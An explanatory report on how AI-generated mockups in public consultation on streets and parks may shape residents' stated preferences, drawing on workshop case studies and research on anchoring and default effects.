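# AI-generated images in public consultation and their effect on stated preferences

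## Generated images in public consultation

When a city plans to rebuild a street or lay out a park, it usually asks nearby residents what they want, a process called public consultation. Planners have long brought drawings, scale models and computer renderings to consultation meetings. Since the early 2020s, some have also brought pictures made by text-to-image models, which are AI systems that turn a written description into an image. This report calls such a picture of a proposed place or object a generated mockup. A generated mockup costs very little and takes seconds to make, so people can ask for one during a meeting and react to it before the meeting ends. Their reactions are then recorded as preferences, but it is unclear how much the picture influenced what they said they wanted.

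*WeDesign* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) describes one of the better-documented cases, a half-day workshop in Montréal with 14 residents, 5 computer scientists, 5 architects and 5 note-takers. The residents included wheelchair users, older people and members of racial, religious and sexual minorities. Participants worked in five groups, each with an AI specialist and an architect or planner, on places such as a suburban park, a pedestrian promenade in a historic district and a downtown plaza. After about half an hour of discussion, they spent three hours writing prompts (written descriptions of a scene), debating the resulting images and writing more prompts. They marked the images they liked with a heart. In total, they wrote about 440 prompts, and Stable Diffusion XL, the model behind the platform, generated four images for each, about 1,760 in all.

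The workshop predates the paper. Nayak, Mushkani and colleagues report in *MID-Space* that annotators recruited through community organisations began labelling images for the same project in spring 2024, after the prompts had been collected. The workshop therefore used a model that was early by 2026 standards.

In a study by Mushkani and colleagues, a generated image showed a wooden bench although the prompt had not mentioned wood, and participants then wrote "wooden bench" into later prompts. The researchers say that such surprises often gave people new directions, and they consider them a benefit that widened participants' imagination. They report no count of these cases and have no record of what participants thought about bench materials beforehand.

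Residents who asked for wooden benches in their prompts may have liked wood all along, because it is warmer to sit on or suits the neighbourhood, and not thought to say so until they saw the picture. In that case, the picture helped them discover, or at least voice, a real preference. Or they may have had no view about benches until the picture suggested one. Running the session again with a steel bench in the picture would separate these explanations. People who really liked wood would object or ask for it anyway, while people who were following the picture would start typing "steel bench". Nobody ran that second session. Both things probably happened, in different people and perhaps in the same person, but a planner cannot work out the proportions by counting the wooden benches in the prompts.

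The effect of generated images on stated preferences matters more because planners lack better evidence. Raymond, Nummi and colleagues list identifying the parties' interests and shared preferences among the tasks of participatory planning. Planners cannot observe how people use a park that does not exist yet, so they have to rely on stated preferences, meaning what people say they want, or would choose or pay, as opposed to what they do. In Montréal, two architects told Mushkani and colleagues that the contract for most large projects requires consultation. If a bench is recorded as a preference during consultation, it can end up in a project brief.

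### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion XL is a diffusion model. To train one, developers add some random noise to each of a very large number of captioned pictures, then train a neural network to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a picture, the program starts with a grid of random numbers. The network uses the prompt to estimate the noise in the grid, and the program removes a little of it. After some tens of rounds (50, in one setting that Nayak and colleagues report), a clean image remains.

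The seed is the number that fixes the starting grid. The program produces the same picture whenever the model, prompt, settings and seed are the same. Changing only the seed produces a different picture, which is how each Montréal prompt yielded four.

The words steer the process through a simple calculation. At each round the network makes one noise estimate with the prompt and another without it, and the program uses

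estimate without prompt + g × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt).

The guidance scale, g, sets how strongly the prompt influences the picture. A user can also supply a negative prompt, which describes what the picture should leave out. This replaces the empty prompt in the formula, so each round moves the picture away from that description. The Montréal groups used negative prompts to get rid of overhead views and futuristic styles.

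Even when a prompt strongly influences a picture, it specifies very little of it. "A bench under trees" leaves open the material, the armrests, the kind of tree, the season and who is sitting there. A picture can't leave these open, so the model has to draw a particular bench. It samples from a probability distribution over pictures, given the prompt, and whatever the prompt doesn't specify tends towards what usually accompanied such words in the training pictures. If most of the benches there were wooden, most of the new ones will be too. A feature that appears in this way, without anyone asking for it, is an unrequested detail. Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *LIVS*, write that image models frequently default to "learned global priors", meaning what is common in pictures from everywhere. This happened to the Montréal residents, who sometimes got a vaguely European city when they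 named their own neighbourhoods.

Making four pictures per prompt raises the odds that a given stray detail appears in at least one of them. If the detail appears in three pictures out of ten, the probability is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. But people can at least see alternatives when a detail differs among the four pictures, whereas they may not recognise a detail that appears in all four as a choice.

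Inpainting regenerates one region of an image and leaves the rest unchanged. The user marks the region, and the program runs the denoising only there, fitting the new patch to its surroundings. A facilitator could use it to change only the bench in a park scene from wood to steel, which is close to the missing experiment.

Participants asked for inpainting, which the WeDesign platform lacked, because correcting one element meant regenerating the entire scene. A group that liked a picture but wanted a wider path had to write a new prompt and risked losing anything the prompt did not name. People learn to word prompts in ways that work with the software, so "wooden bench" in the next prompt may have meant only "keep that bench", which is a weaker statement than a preference for wood.

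Other tools start from a photograph. The University of Turku (2025) describes workshops in Finland where a program called UrbanistAI placed generated designs onto photographs of the site. In one workshop, ten residents of the Jyrkkälä neighbourhood, most of them over 65, spent two and a half hours choosing a spot to redesign, generating greener versions of it and picking their favourites. A photograph fixes much of what a text prompt leaves open, such as the buildings and the width of the street, but the model still has to invent whatever is new.

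### Shown images and prompted images

Residents helped make the pictures in Montréal and Jyrkkälä, but often they don't. For *AI-generated urban greening scenarios* (2026), researchers used image models to prepare fifteen pictures of greener public space at five sites in a former industrial district of Gdańsk, Poland, before they surveyed anyone. Local residents supported the scenarios more than students of architecture and planning did. The Gdańsk pictures are shown images, which the organiser prepares and presents to people. The pictures in Montréal were prompted images, which come from participants' own words during the session.

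With a shown image, the organiser can influence respondents before anyone has spoken, by deciding what to depict and which of the model's attempts to keep. Respondents then choose among the results. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, a dissertation that grew out of the Montréal work, argues that generated images can set the terms of debate because they show some design options and leave out others. With a prompted image, people speak first, and the influence comes afterwards, from what the model adds to their words or drops from them. Prompted images are safer in one respect, because people can compare the picture with what they described. Urban Design Forum's *Rethinking Co-Design Strategy for the Sunnyside Vision Plan* recounts workshops in which participants filled in worksheets about the place they imagined. The organisers fed the worksheets to an image model, and the participants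 compared the printed pictures with their original ideas.

A workshop in Japan used both images prepared in advance and images generated from the participants' discussion, and recordings make it possible to follow the role of each. Kubota, Maruya and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops*, brought 31 people to a science museum in September 2025 to imagine future cities with digital signs. Each of the eight groups chose a setting, and its members spent about five minutes writing down ideas. The facilitators then showed them an image prepared in advance, which did not reflect those ideas. Next, the facilitators turned the group's discussion into prompts, sometimes generated several images and chose among them, and showed the group the result. The cycle ran for two to four rounds.

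The models here were newer than Montréal's, but they also added details that nobody had asked for. One group remarked on drones in its picture that it had not proposed. In another group's picture, the signs came out semi-transparent, and a participant argued that transparent displays could carry information without spoiling the existing cityscape. Unlike in the case of the wooden bench, this participant gave a reason, which is some evidence of discovery, though people are also good at finding reasons for what is already in front of them. A member of the same group observed that the AI "fills in missing information on its own".

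Kubota and colleagues also recorded the model leaving out things people had asked for. In one group, several people wanted signs that would help in a disaster. The facilitator included missing persons and relief supplies in the prompt, but the picture showed mostly roads. The discussion then turned to lanes and road markings. One participant asked where the park had gone and made no further recorded contribution. Nobody had argued against the disaster signs or voted them down. A list of the group's preferences made at the end of the session would have understated a concern that had been prominent at the start.

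Images do not always make people favor what they show, though. Another group had proposed screens on bridges, road surfaces and guardrails, but recoiled when it saw them all in one street. One member complained that almost nothing natural was left, and another said that the discussion had changed their mind. This is the study's strongest evidence for discovery, because people learned from the image what their own proposals would look like together. Even so, one of them also said that the street looked like a place with a lot of crime and wanted it brighter, and that gloom may have come from the model rather than the proposals.

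Writing the prompt is another point at which people can influence the images. In the Montréal workshop, AI specialists advised on the wording, while in Japan the facilitators wrote the prompts themselves. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have built CoDesignAI, a collaborative design tool in which large language models support cooperation among residents. When a language model both summarises the discussion and writes the prompt, what people said passes through that model and the image generator before they see an image.

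### Why organisers use them

Generated images appeal mostly because they are quick and cheap to make, and because most people cannot draw. One of the six planning and design professionals whom Mushkani and colleagues interviewed called it "a challenge to draw what you think", and said that people who can comment on an image feel better represented. All six thought that early visuals help non-specialists put their preferences into words. The residents found the session less dry than an ordinary presentation, and one said it felt as if everyone was brainstorming together. *User‑centered evaluation of visual generative AI for city design* (Ratti, 2025) reports that 24 members of an academic planning community also valued quick pictures that got people talking, though they had trouble with imprecise prompts and unpredictable results. According to a case study of Helsinki's Summer Streets on Apolitical,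 a network for public servants, a shared visual language is meant to help a group reach consensus. Such consensus is a benefit only if the group would have endorsed the same thing without the picture.

Participants in Montréal complained that typing "wheelchair-friendly benches" produced wheelchairs scattered around the scene, while the model seldom adjusted ramp slopes or the clearance around a bench. French speakers switched to English because the model handled it better, and some settled for simpler words than they would otherwise have used. The professionals worried that the images looked too polished. One warned that "an infinity of images can create expectations too high", and others wanted to know what data the model had been trained on. They would use the tool early, for exploration, and make clear that the images were not commitments. The team had watermarked its images for this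 reason.

Some of these faults are specific to a model from 2023 and should not be attributed to later ones. Better models will still add unrequested details, because these come from short prompts as much as from weak models. For example, a better model will draw the ramp correctly when the prompt asks for one, but it will still add a material for the bench if the prompt doesn't specify it.

### Practice in 2026

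*Enhancing participatory urban design with AI-generated visualisations* (2026) concerns Nelson, a small New Zealand city trying to revive its centre. The researchers used AI to visualise three scenarios from revitalisation strategies abroad and brought the pictures to workshops. They compared introducing the images before engagement with introducing them during it, and describe the choice as a trade-off between efficiency and inclusivity. They found that the pictures improved understanding and people's sense of ownership, but could mislead when they were too polished or wrong about the place. Tavakolinia's doctoral thesis *Cultivating urban vitality in small historic city centres* (2025), also about Nelson, found that what community groups wanted for the centre differed significantly by age, ethnicity, profession and travel experience. Any small set of pictures prepared in advance would therefore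 have left out some of what they wanted.

People also share generated mockups outside public meetings. In July 2026 Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that people were posting AI images of the city on social media as part of its long dispute over housing. In April an anonymous user had posted an image of the low-rise Marina district filled with towers to mock YIMBYs ("yes in my back yard"), who support more building. YIMBYs replied that it was an improvement, and some posted refined versions. Kat Scott, a software engineer tired of jokes about her own neighbourhood, responded with one image of San Francisco with Vienna-style social housing and another of the city made up entirely of single-family homes.

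Sarah Jones, who directs the development agency of neighbouring Marin County, expects such pictures to harden opinion, because opponents of density will see what they fear and supporters will like the same image. If Jones is right, a picture can move people in opposite directions, and average opinion might not change. The activist Armand Domalewski pointed out that opponents of housing were making such images in Photoshop years ago, and thought it too early to say whether AI had changed the debate. These are opinions from people close to the dispute, and nobody there measured the effect. However, Nayak and colleagues cite an experiment in which generated pictures of car-free American cities raised support for sustainable transport policies.

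Nayak and colleagues later used all 440 Montréal prompts to help build a dataset of people's preferences among generated images, and then adjusted Stable Diffusion XL to fit those preferences. People may have picked up some of the words in their prompts from the model's pictures, so those pictures may have influenced the data used to retrain it.

The first question about generated images in public consultation is whether seeing one changes the preferences people state, and by how much. The second is whether a changed answer is still good evidence of what those people value.

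## Anchoring, and whether a picture can be an anchor

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that considering a number, even an irrelevant one, can shift people's later judgements. They call this effect anchoring. A mockup full of trees might similarly shift people's answers to a question about trees.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median answer was 25 per cent in the group whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 per cent in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Participants had watched the spin, so they had no reason to treat the number as evidence. Paying them for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

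In most later experiments, people also compare the quantity with a number before estimating it. The comparison ensures that they have considered the number, not just seen it. Consultations rarely include that step. Few residents count the trees when a facilitator shows them a picture of a street and asks what they think of it.

### Why the number pulls

Hardly anyone doubts that numbers anchor estimates of fact. People disagree about why, and the answer affects whether we should expect pictures to act as anchors too.

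Tversky and Kahneman themselves explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move towards values that seem more reasonable, and stop too soon, typically at the first value they find acceptable. Suppose someone would accept anything from 20 to 40 trees on their street. They would stop at 40 if they started from 60, and at 20 if they started from 5.

Another explanation, selective accessibility, is that people look for reasons why the anchor might be right, and those reasons are still fresh in their minds when they make their estimate. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe an experiment in which Mussweiler and Strack asked about the average price of a German car. People were quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW" after a high anchor, and "Golf" and "VW" after a low one. In the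 same way, a resident who wonders whether fifty trees would suit the street may think of shade and birdsong before blocked gutters.

Frederick and Mochon proposed that the anchor changes how people use the scale. After someone has been thinking about a small number of pounds, 1,000 pounds seems like a lot, so they give a lower figure for a giraffe's weight while imagining the same giraffe. This explanation would worry planners least, because residents would want the same street as before and only describe it with a different number. But *Anchoring without scale distortion* reports evidence against it. After seeing the anchor, people answered twelve questions about other values on the same scale before giving their estimate. The original anchor still affected the estimate, while the value they had considered just before answering had little effect.

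The last explanation is that people take the anchor as a hint. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a river is longer than 2,000 miles probably has a reason for picking 2,000. Yoon and colleagues cite work by Frederick, Mochon and Danilowitz, who found weaker anchoring when the number came from the serial number of a receipt in the participant's own wallet than when it appeared in the question. If this is the main mechanism, much anchoring comes from people reasonably treating an uninformative number as informative.

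If anchoring comes from insufficient adjustment, people with less time to adjust should end up closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies that tested this with 898 people in total, with hypotheses and analysis plans published in advance. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number that was half or twice the true length. About half of them had roughly two minutes for the whole task. On average, people's estimates were about 1,570 km longer for the rivers with high anchors, although the two sets of rivers were equally long. This gap was 1,629 km for the people in a hurry and 1,507 km for the others, a difference well within chance. The other three studies found no effect of time either.

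This is decent evidence against the model, though the four studies don't count equally. Two of them used unusual ways of answering and did not produce ordinary anchoring overall, so there was little anchoring for time pressure to strengthen. The fourth is more useful because it limited the time for each question, produced ordinary anchoring and still found no effect of time. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the model but still think some kind of adjustment model is the most promising.

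*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, reports partly contrary results. Anchoring was stronger when people had something else to keep in mind, as the adjustment model predicts. This is hard to reconcile with the null results for time pressure, since distraction and hurry should cut adjustment short in much the same way. More extreme anchors also had larger effects, and anchors that were less diagnostic, meaning less informative about the answer, had smaller ones. The overall pattern fitted selective accessibility poorly. No explanation has been established, but the result for diagnostic anchors suggests that people partly treat anchors as hints, and the research on prices supports this more strongly.

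### Measuring the pull

Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, devised a way to compare the strength of anchoring across questions. Their anchoring index is

(median answer of the high-anchor group − median answer of the low-anchor group) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor).

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors. For the length of the Mississippi, anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles gave median estimates of 300 and 1,500 miles, so the index is 1,200/1,930, or 0.62. For the wheel of fortune, it is 20/55, or 0.36.

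In an invented example of using the index with mockups, a city divides residents into two groups at random and shows one group a street with 10 trees and the other the same street with 50. It then asks everyone how many trees they want. The median answer is 18 in the first group and 30 in the second. The index is (30 − 18)/(50 − 10) = 12/40 = 0.30, so on average each ten extra trees in the picture raised the median answer by three.

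The city can't tell from that figure alone which picture moved the answers. Jacowitz and Kahneman also had a calibration group, which answered without an anchor. If a third group of residents saw no picture and wanted a median of 20 trees, the 50-tree picture would have raised the median by 10 out of a possible 30, or 0.33, and the 10-tree picture would have lowered it by 2 out of a possible 10, or 0.20.

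The calibration group's answers also help in choosing the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman used the 15th and 85th percentiles, so that one anchor was low and the other high by the standards of people who had seen neither. If both anchors are too high, the index can miss their effect. For example, if nobody would accept more than 40 trees, pictures with 60 and 90 trees might both produce an answer of 40, and the index would be zero even though both pictures had pushed people to the top of their range.

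The index describes groups and has no good equivalent for individuals. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that existing measures of a person's susceptibility are unreliable. A planner therefore can't pick out the residents who are easily anchored and discount their answers.

### Anchored prices

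The number of trees a person wants has no correct answer, unlike the number of African countries in the United Nations. Experiments on the prices people put on things are closer to consultation, because their participants also state a preference.

In the best known of these, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (*Coherent Arbitrariness*) showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their US social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. The sales could really happen, and the rules made it best for students to state their true maximum. The table gives the average maximum for the fifth of students with the lowest digits and the fifth with the highest.

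| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 |

Although the amounts moved this much, the students' rankings hardly changed. More than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the lesser one. On this evidence, a planner would do better to ask which of two streets people prefer than how many trees they want, at least when one street is plainly a better version of the other, as with the two wines.

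Ariely and colleagues suggest that people arrive with a range of acceptable prices rather than a single price. If a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine, an offer of $25 falls inside the range, and the student could go either way. Having said yes, though, they treat the answer as a precedent and keep later answers consistent with it. (Whether such people have a true price at all is a separate question.)

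A second experiment addressed the objection that the students might not have known what the goods were worth to them. All 132 participants heard an unpleasant high-pitched noise before saying how much they would want to be paid to hear it again. Those who had first considered a hypothetical payment of 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60, and those who had seen no anchor asked for 44. The anchoring index, calculated from averages instead of medians, is about 0.49.

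Anchoring effects have been even larger for public goods, which are closer still to parks and streets. Green, Jacowitz, Kahneman and McFadden asked people whether they would pay a given amount to, for example, save 50,000 seabirds from small oil spills or improve California's highways, and then asked for the most they would pay. People who were first asked about a higher amount gave much higher answers.

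Later experiments on prices mostly found less anchoring, and their results conflicted. Yoon and colleagues compared several of them. A Swedish team found anchoring for five of six products. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, using computer-generated numbers, found it for none of their six, and another team could not reproduce the result with the noise. Yoon and colleagues then repeated the product experiment with 116 students, and their result fell between those of the two earlier product experiments. For the four products most like the originals, the 20% of students with the highest anchors offered 1.3 to 1.8 times as much as the 20% with the lowest.

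*Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, combined 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell. The average correlation between the anchor and the stated price was 0.267 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.34), which means that about 7 per cent of the variation in prices was associated with the anchor. An effect of this size is enough to bias a consultation, but it is much smaller than the business students' results suggested. More recent studies tended to find smaller effects. The seabird study was an outlier, with a correlation above 0.8.

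The correlation varied with the type of anchor. It was 0.205 in studies with openly random anchors, 0.275 when the researchers gave a fixed number without explaining it, and 0.415 when the number had some relevance to the product, such as the price another buyer had supposedly paid. A planner's picture of a proposed street is more like another buyer's price than like a random number.

Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative*, took unusual care to make it obvious that the anchor was random. Each of 316 people in Amsterdam received a bottle of wine and rolled a ten-sided die twice to set a price between €0 and €9.90. They said whether they would sell the bottle at that price, then stated the lowest price they would take. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls for €5.79,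 a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was large enough that it should have detected any effect of practical importance.

Ioannidis and colleagues then sorted earlier experiments by how informative the anchor would have seemed to participants. Transparently uninformative anchors had no effect on valuations, while informative or doubtful ones had a sizeable effect, especially for unfamiliar goods. They put social security numbers in the doubtful group because about a third of participants in one earlier experiment had believed the number was informative. They think anchors affect valuations mostly because people mistake an irrelevant number for a relevant one.

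Ioannidis and colleagues may well be right, but the evidence on uninformative anchors is limited to their own experiment and four results from Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis. Yoon and colleagues had some of their students draw the anchor from a deck of numbered cards, and found as much anchoring as with social security numbers. Ioannidis and colleagues count this as a doubtful anchor too, because the instructions did not rule out a link between the card and the product's price. The objection is fair, but it lets them discount a result that conflicts with their view, and a card from a shuffled deck looks about as random as a roll of a die.

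The largest synthesis, Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers judgements of every kind. It includes 2,601 effects, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one. The average gap between high-anchor and low-anchor answers, g, was 0.825 standard deviations, and it remained large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the high-anchor group gives a higher answer than one from the low-anchor group about 72 per cent of the time. Effects were weaker or absent for random numbers, numbers that people merely saw in passing, and anchors on a different dimension from the answer.

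Anchoring is real, and its average effect on preferences is moderate. The size of the effect in a given case seems to depend heavily on whether people think the number is informative.

### From numbers to pictures

A mockup shows many values at once. One street scene might contain thirty trees, a three-metre path, six-storey buildings and a dozen pedestrians. Li and colleagues excluded experiments that gave people several anchors, reasoning that people process several anchors differently from one, so a planner cannot use their averages to estimate how far any single value in such a scene would shift people's answers.

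People may also fail to register the values. Yoon and colleagues cite an experiment by Wilson and others in which people who copied out a number five times showed anchoring, while people who copied it once answered like those who had seen no number. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* argues that the evidence for anchoring on unrelated numbers seen in passing does not survive scrutiny, consistent with Schley and Weingarten's weak or null results. If residents never notice that a picture contains thirty trees, the number is unlikely to affect their answers much, although an impression of many trees might.

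Anchors can work nearly as well without a comparison question. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.276 in studies that used the standard procedure and 0.249 in studies that departed from it. Many of the latter attached the number to the thing people were judging, by putting it on the product or telling people a house's listing price. When the number was not on the same scale as the judgment, as with a meal at a restaurant called "Studio 17" or "Studio 97", the average correlation was only 0.141 and could have been zero. The trees in a mockup are shown on the street people are judging, so they are more like the listing price than the restaurant's name.

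An anchor does not have to be a number. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2006), in *The long and short of it*, asked people to reproduce a length, weight or loudness they had just encountered by adjusting one that was either too small or too large. People who started too small ended lower than people who started too large. For example, people who extended a short line drew a shorter line than people who cut back a long one.

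This is close to what happens when a group edits a picture. One group might start with a bare street and ask for more trees until it is satisfied, while another starts with a densely planted one and asks for fewer. If the result carries over, the first group will end up with fewer trees. Tools that place designs onto photographs, like the one in Jyrkkälä, start from the existing street, which will often be a low anchor for greenery.

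Taking the picture away may not remove the anchor. LeBoeuf and Shafir's participants also gave low answers when they had no anchor, and the researchers suggest that people who build up from nothing in effect start from a very low anchor. A resident who imagines an empty street and adds trees one at a time could stop early for the same reason. The comparison is limited, though, because LeBoeuf and Shafir could check answers against the length of the original line, whereas two groups that want different numbers of trees show only that the starting point mattered.

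Oppenheimer, LeBoeuf and Brewer (2008), in *Anchors aweigh*, tested whether a physical anchor could shift a numerical answer. Students copied three lines that were either 3.5 inches or one inch long, then estimated the length of the Mississippi in a seemingly unrelated task. The long-line group's estimates averaged 1,224 miles and the short-line group's averaged 720. Other participants copied the same lines and estimated the July temperature in Honolulu, and the two groups' averages differed by 3.5 degrees Fahrenheit. The proposed explanation is that long lines bring largeness to mind, whatever the question.

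If that were right, a mockup with enormous trees might raise the number of benches people ask for. These experiments aren't enough to make that believable, because the samples were small (71 and 98 people) and the temperature result only just reached statistical significance. Schley and Weingarten's finding of weak or null effects across dimensions also counts against it.

A third experiment by Oppenheimer and colleagues is more relevant to pictures. Students who copied a long line in the shape of the Mississippi again gave higher estimates of the river's length than those who copied a short one, 1,368 miles against 900. Other students traced the same two lines on maps of the United States, a small map for the short line and a large map for the long one. The difference disappeared, with averages of 1,456 miles for the long line and 1,541 for the short one. The map gave the line a scale, so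 the students judged the river against the country rather than the page. A mockup also has a scale, set by the doors, cars and people next to each tree. Printing the picture larger should therefore have little effect, while drawing bigger trees beside the same houses might have more.

Food packaging is a more direct case of a pictured quantity acting as an anchor. Madzharov and Block (2010), in *Effects of product unit image on consumption of snack foods*, found that people expected a package to contain more when it showed 15 pretzels than when it showed 3, and that they also ate more. This happened even when they also had verbal information, and without anyone asking them whether the package held more or fewer than 15 pretzels. Scarpi, Pizzi and Pichierri (2019), in *Eating With Your Eyes*, found that the number of items shown mattered for foods whose pieces are a fairly standard size, while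 the size of the picture mattered more for foods whose pieces vary.

Still, a package is supposed to tell people what is inside, so it is not foolish to expect more food when the picture shows more. The picture also affected how much people believed was inside and how much they ate, rather than how many pretzels they said they would like. The nearest equivalent in a consultation would be residents who see a leafy mockup and conclude that the city intends to plant a lot of trees.

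Pictured anchors can also push people's estimates away from them. In their second study, Röseler and colleagues asked people to mark the distance between two cities on a line, with a red triangle showing the anchor. Raising the anchor by 100 km lowered estimates by about 56 km. This could partly be an artefact. The hints in the river study told people whether the true value lay above or below the anchor, and if the hints about cities did so too, people may simply have moved to the correct side of the triangle. But people may also react against an anchor when they can see it next to the answer. The group in Japan that recoiled from the street full of screens it had proposed did something similar, although its members could also have been learning what their proposal looked like.

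### Which pictures are anchors

In the strict sense, an image is an anchor when it shows an amount, people notice that amount and then answer on the same scale, and the amount carries no information relevant to their answer. The number of trees, the width of a path and the height of a building can all meet the first condition. The wooden bench from Montréal cannot, because wood and steel are not points on a scale, so the anchoring index could not be calculated. If the picture did make people ask for wood, a default effect (people keeping whatever is already in place) or design fixation (people reusing features of an example they have seen) would be a better description. The picture in Japan changed the subject of a conversation from disaster signs to road markings. People might say that it anchored the discussion, but it was not an anchor in the strict sense either.

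The requirement that the amount be uninformative is the hardest for mockups to meet. The number of trees in a generated street depends partly on the seed, which is as arbitrary as Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. But residents see only a picture that the city has chosen to show them, and if it has fifty trees, they may reasonably conclude that fifty would fit or that the planners want fifty. Ioannidis and colleagues would call this a doubtful anchor, the kind that does affect valuations. The larger effects in the literature are therefore probably the better guide to mockups, but in those cases people may be responding to what they take to be information. If the city does plan to plant fifty trees, residents are right to treat the picture as information, and their response isn't anchoring in the strict sense.

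Prompted images should act more like an anchor set by rolling a die. Participants type one description and see four pictures, perhaps with twelve trees in one and thirty in another, and it is fairly obvious that nobody chose either number. If Ioannidis and colleagues are right, the number of trees should influence participants less than it would in a single finished picture. A facilitator could undo some of this advantage by pointing to one of the four and asking whether it has too many trees or too few, because the standard anchoring experiment begins with that kind of question.

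## Defaults, and the details an image generator fills in

A default is whatever takes effect if nobody acts. The street in a city's rendering is the default if the city will build it unless residents object, but the existing road is the default if the city will leave it alone unless residents ask for a change. The default effect is people's tendency to keep an option because it is the default, even if they would not have picked it from a list with no default.

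With an anchor, people still give their own answer. Suppose a resident would have asked for twenty trees but, after seeing a picture with fifty, asks for thirty. The fifty trees in the picture were an anchor for her. If her neighbour says nothing about trees and the street gets fifty because the picture had fifty, that number was a default for him, and he may never have thought about it. A default can also be a feature that cannot be an anchor, such as a wooden bench that stays in a plan because nobody took it out.

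### Consent by doing nothing

The best-known evidence on defaults concerns organ donation. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. One group imagined moving to a state where people are donors only if they sign up, and 42 per cent agreed to donate. A second group imagined a state where everyone is a donor unless they opt out, and 82 per cent stayed donors. Both groups could change the default with one click. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79 per cent chose to donate.

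Under the opt-in rule, 58 per cent stayed non-donors, but only 21 per cent of the people who had to choose picked that option. If the groups were alike, at least 37 of every 58 people who kept the default, or nearly two thirds, would have chosen differently if they had been made to choose. The opt-out default did little harm in this sense because it happened to match what most people chose when they had to.

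Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. Where people had to sign up to be donors, the share who had done so ranged from 4 per cent in Denmark to 28 per cent in the Netherlands, where a campaign had included more than 12 million letters. Where people were donors unless they objected, the share ranged from 86 per cent in Sweden to 99.98 per cent in Austria. The latter figures count as consenting everyone who had not opted out, including people who had never heard of the rule.

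Actual organ donations differed far less. After allowing for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out rule raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16 per cent. Families sometimes object, and doctors hesitate to rely on a default. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of the later evidence, also treats presumed consent as one factor among many. Families and doctors evidently don't treat silence as consent, and a planner is less careful than they are if he counts features of a mockup as preferences because nobody opposed them.

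### Why people keep defaults

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, use an existing framework in which defaults influence people through three channels: accepting the default takes less effort, the default can look like a recommendation, and people measure losses from it. Each channel has a counterpart in a consultation.

Keeping a default takes no effort, but objecting to a rendering may mean writing a letter or spending an evening at a meeting. In the Montréal workshop, objecting required a new prompt, which could spoil the parts of the picture that the group liked.

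People also read a default as advice from whoever set it. A picture that a planner presents with the city's logo looks like a recommendation, even if the planner only meant to start a conversation. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite experiments in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the person setting them, so the picture may influence residents less if they suspect the city has already decided.

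Finally, people judge the alternatives against the default, and they weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If the default is a mockup with a row of trees, people see a version without them as a loss, although the real street never had any. If the session starts from a photograph of the existing street, people see the trees as a gain and the missing parking spaces as the loss.

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, covering 73,675 people. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake of the preselected option by 0.68 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely, and sampling error accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation. The effect was significant in the expected direction in 46 comparisons, not significant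 in ten and in the opposite direction in two.

Two coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each channel. Effects were larger where the default looked like a recommendation or like the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence about consultations because the experiments seldom made opting out difficult. Real institutions sometimes do, as when Chile replaced a tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement.

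Defaults also had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller effects on environmental ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people hold their environmental preferences more firmly. If so, a mockup's defaults should have more effect on whether people want armrests on the bench, which few have formed a view about, than on whether they want trees on the street.

### The dispute over publication bias

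A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. In 2022 Mertens and others combined 447 measured effects of nudges and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Critics replied that publication bias had inflated this average.

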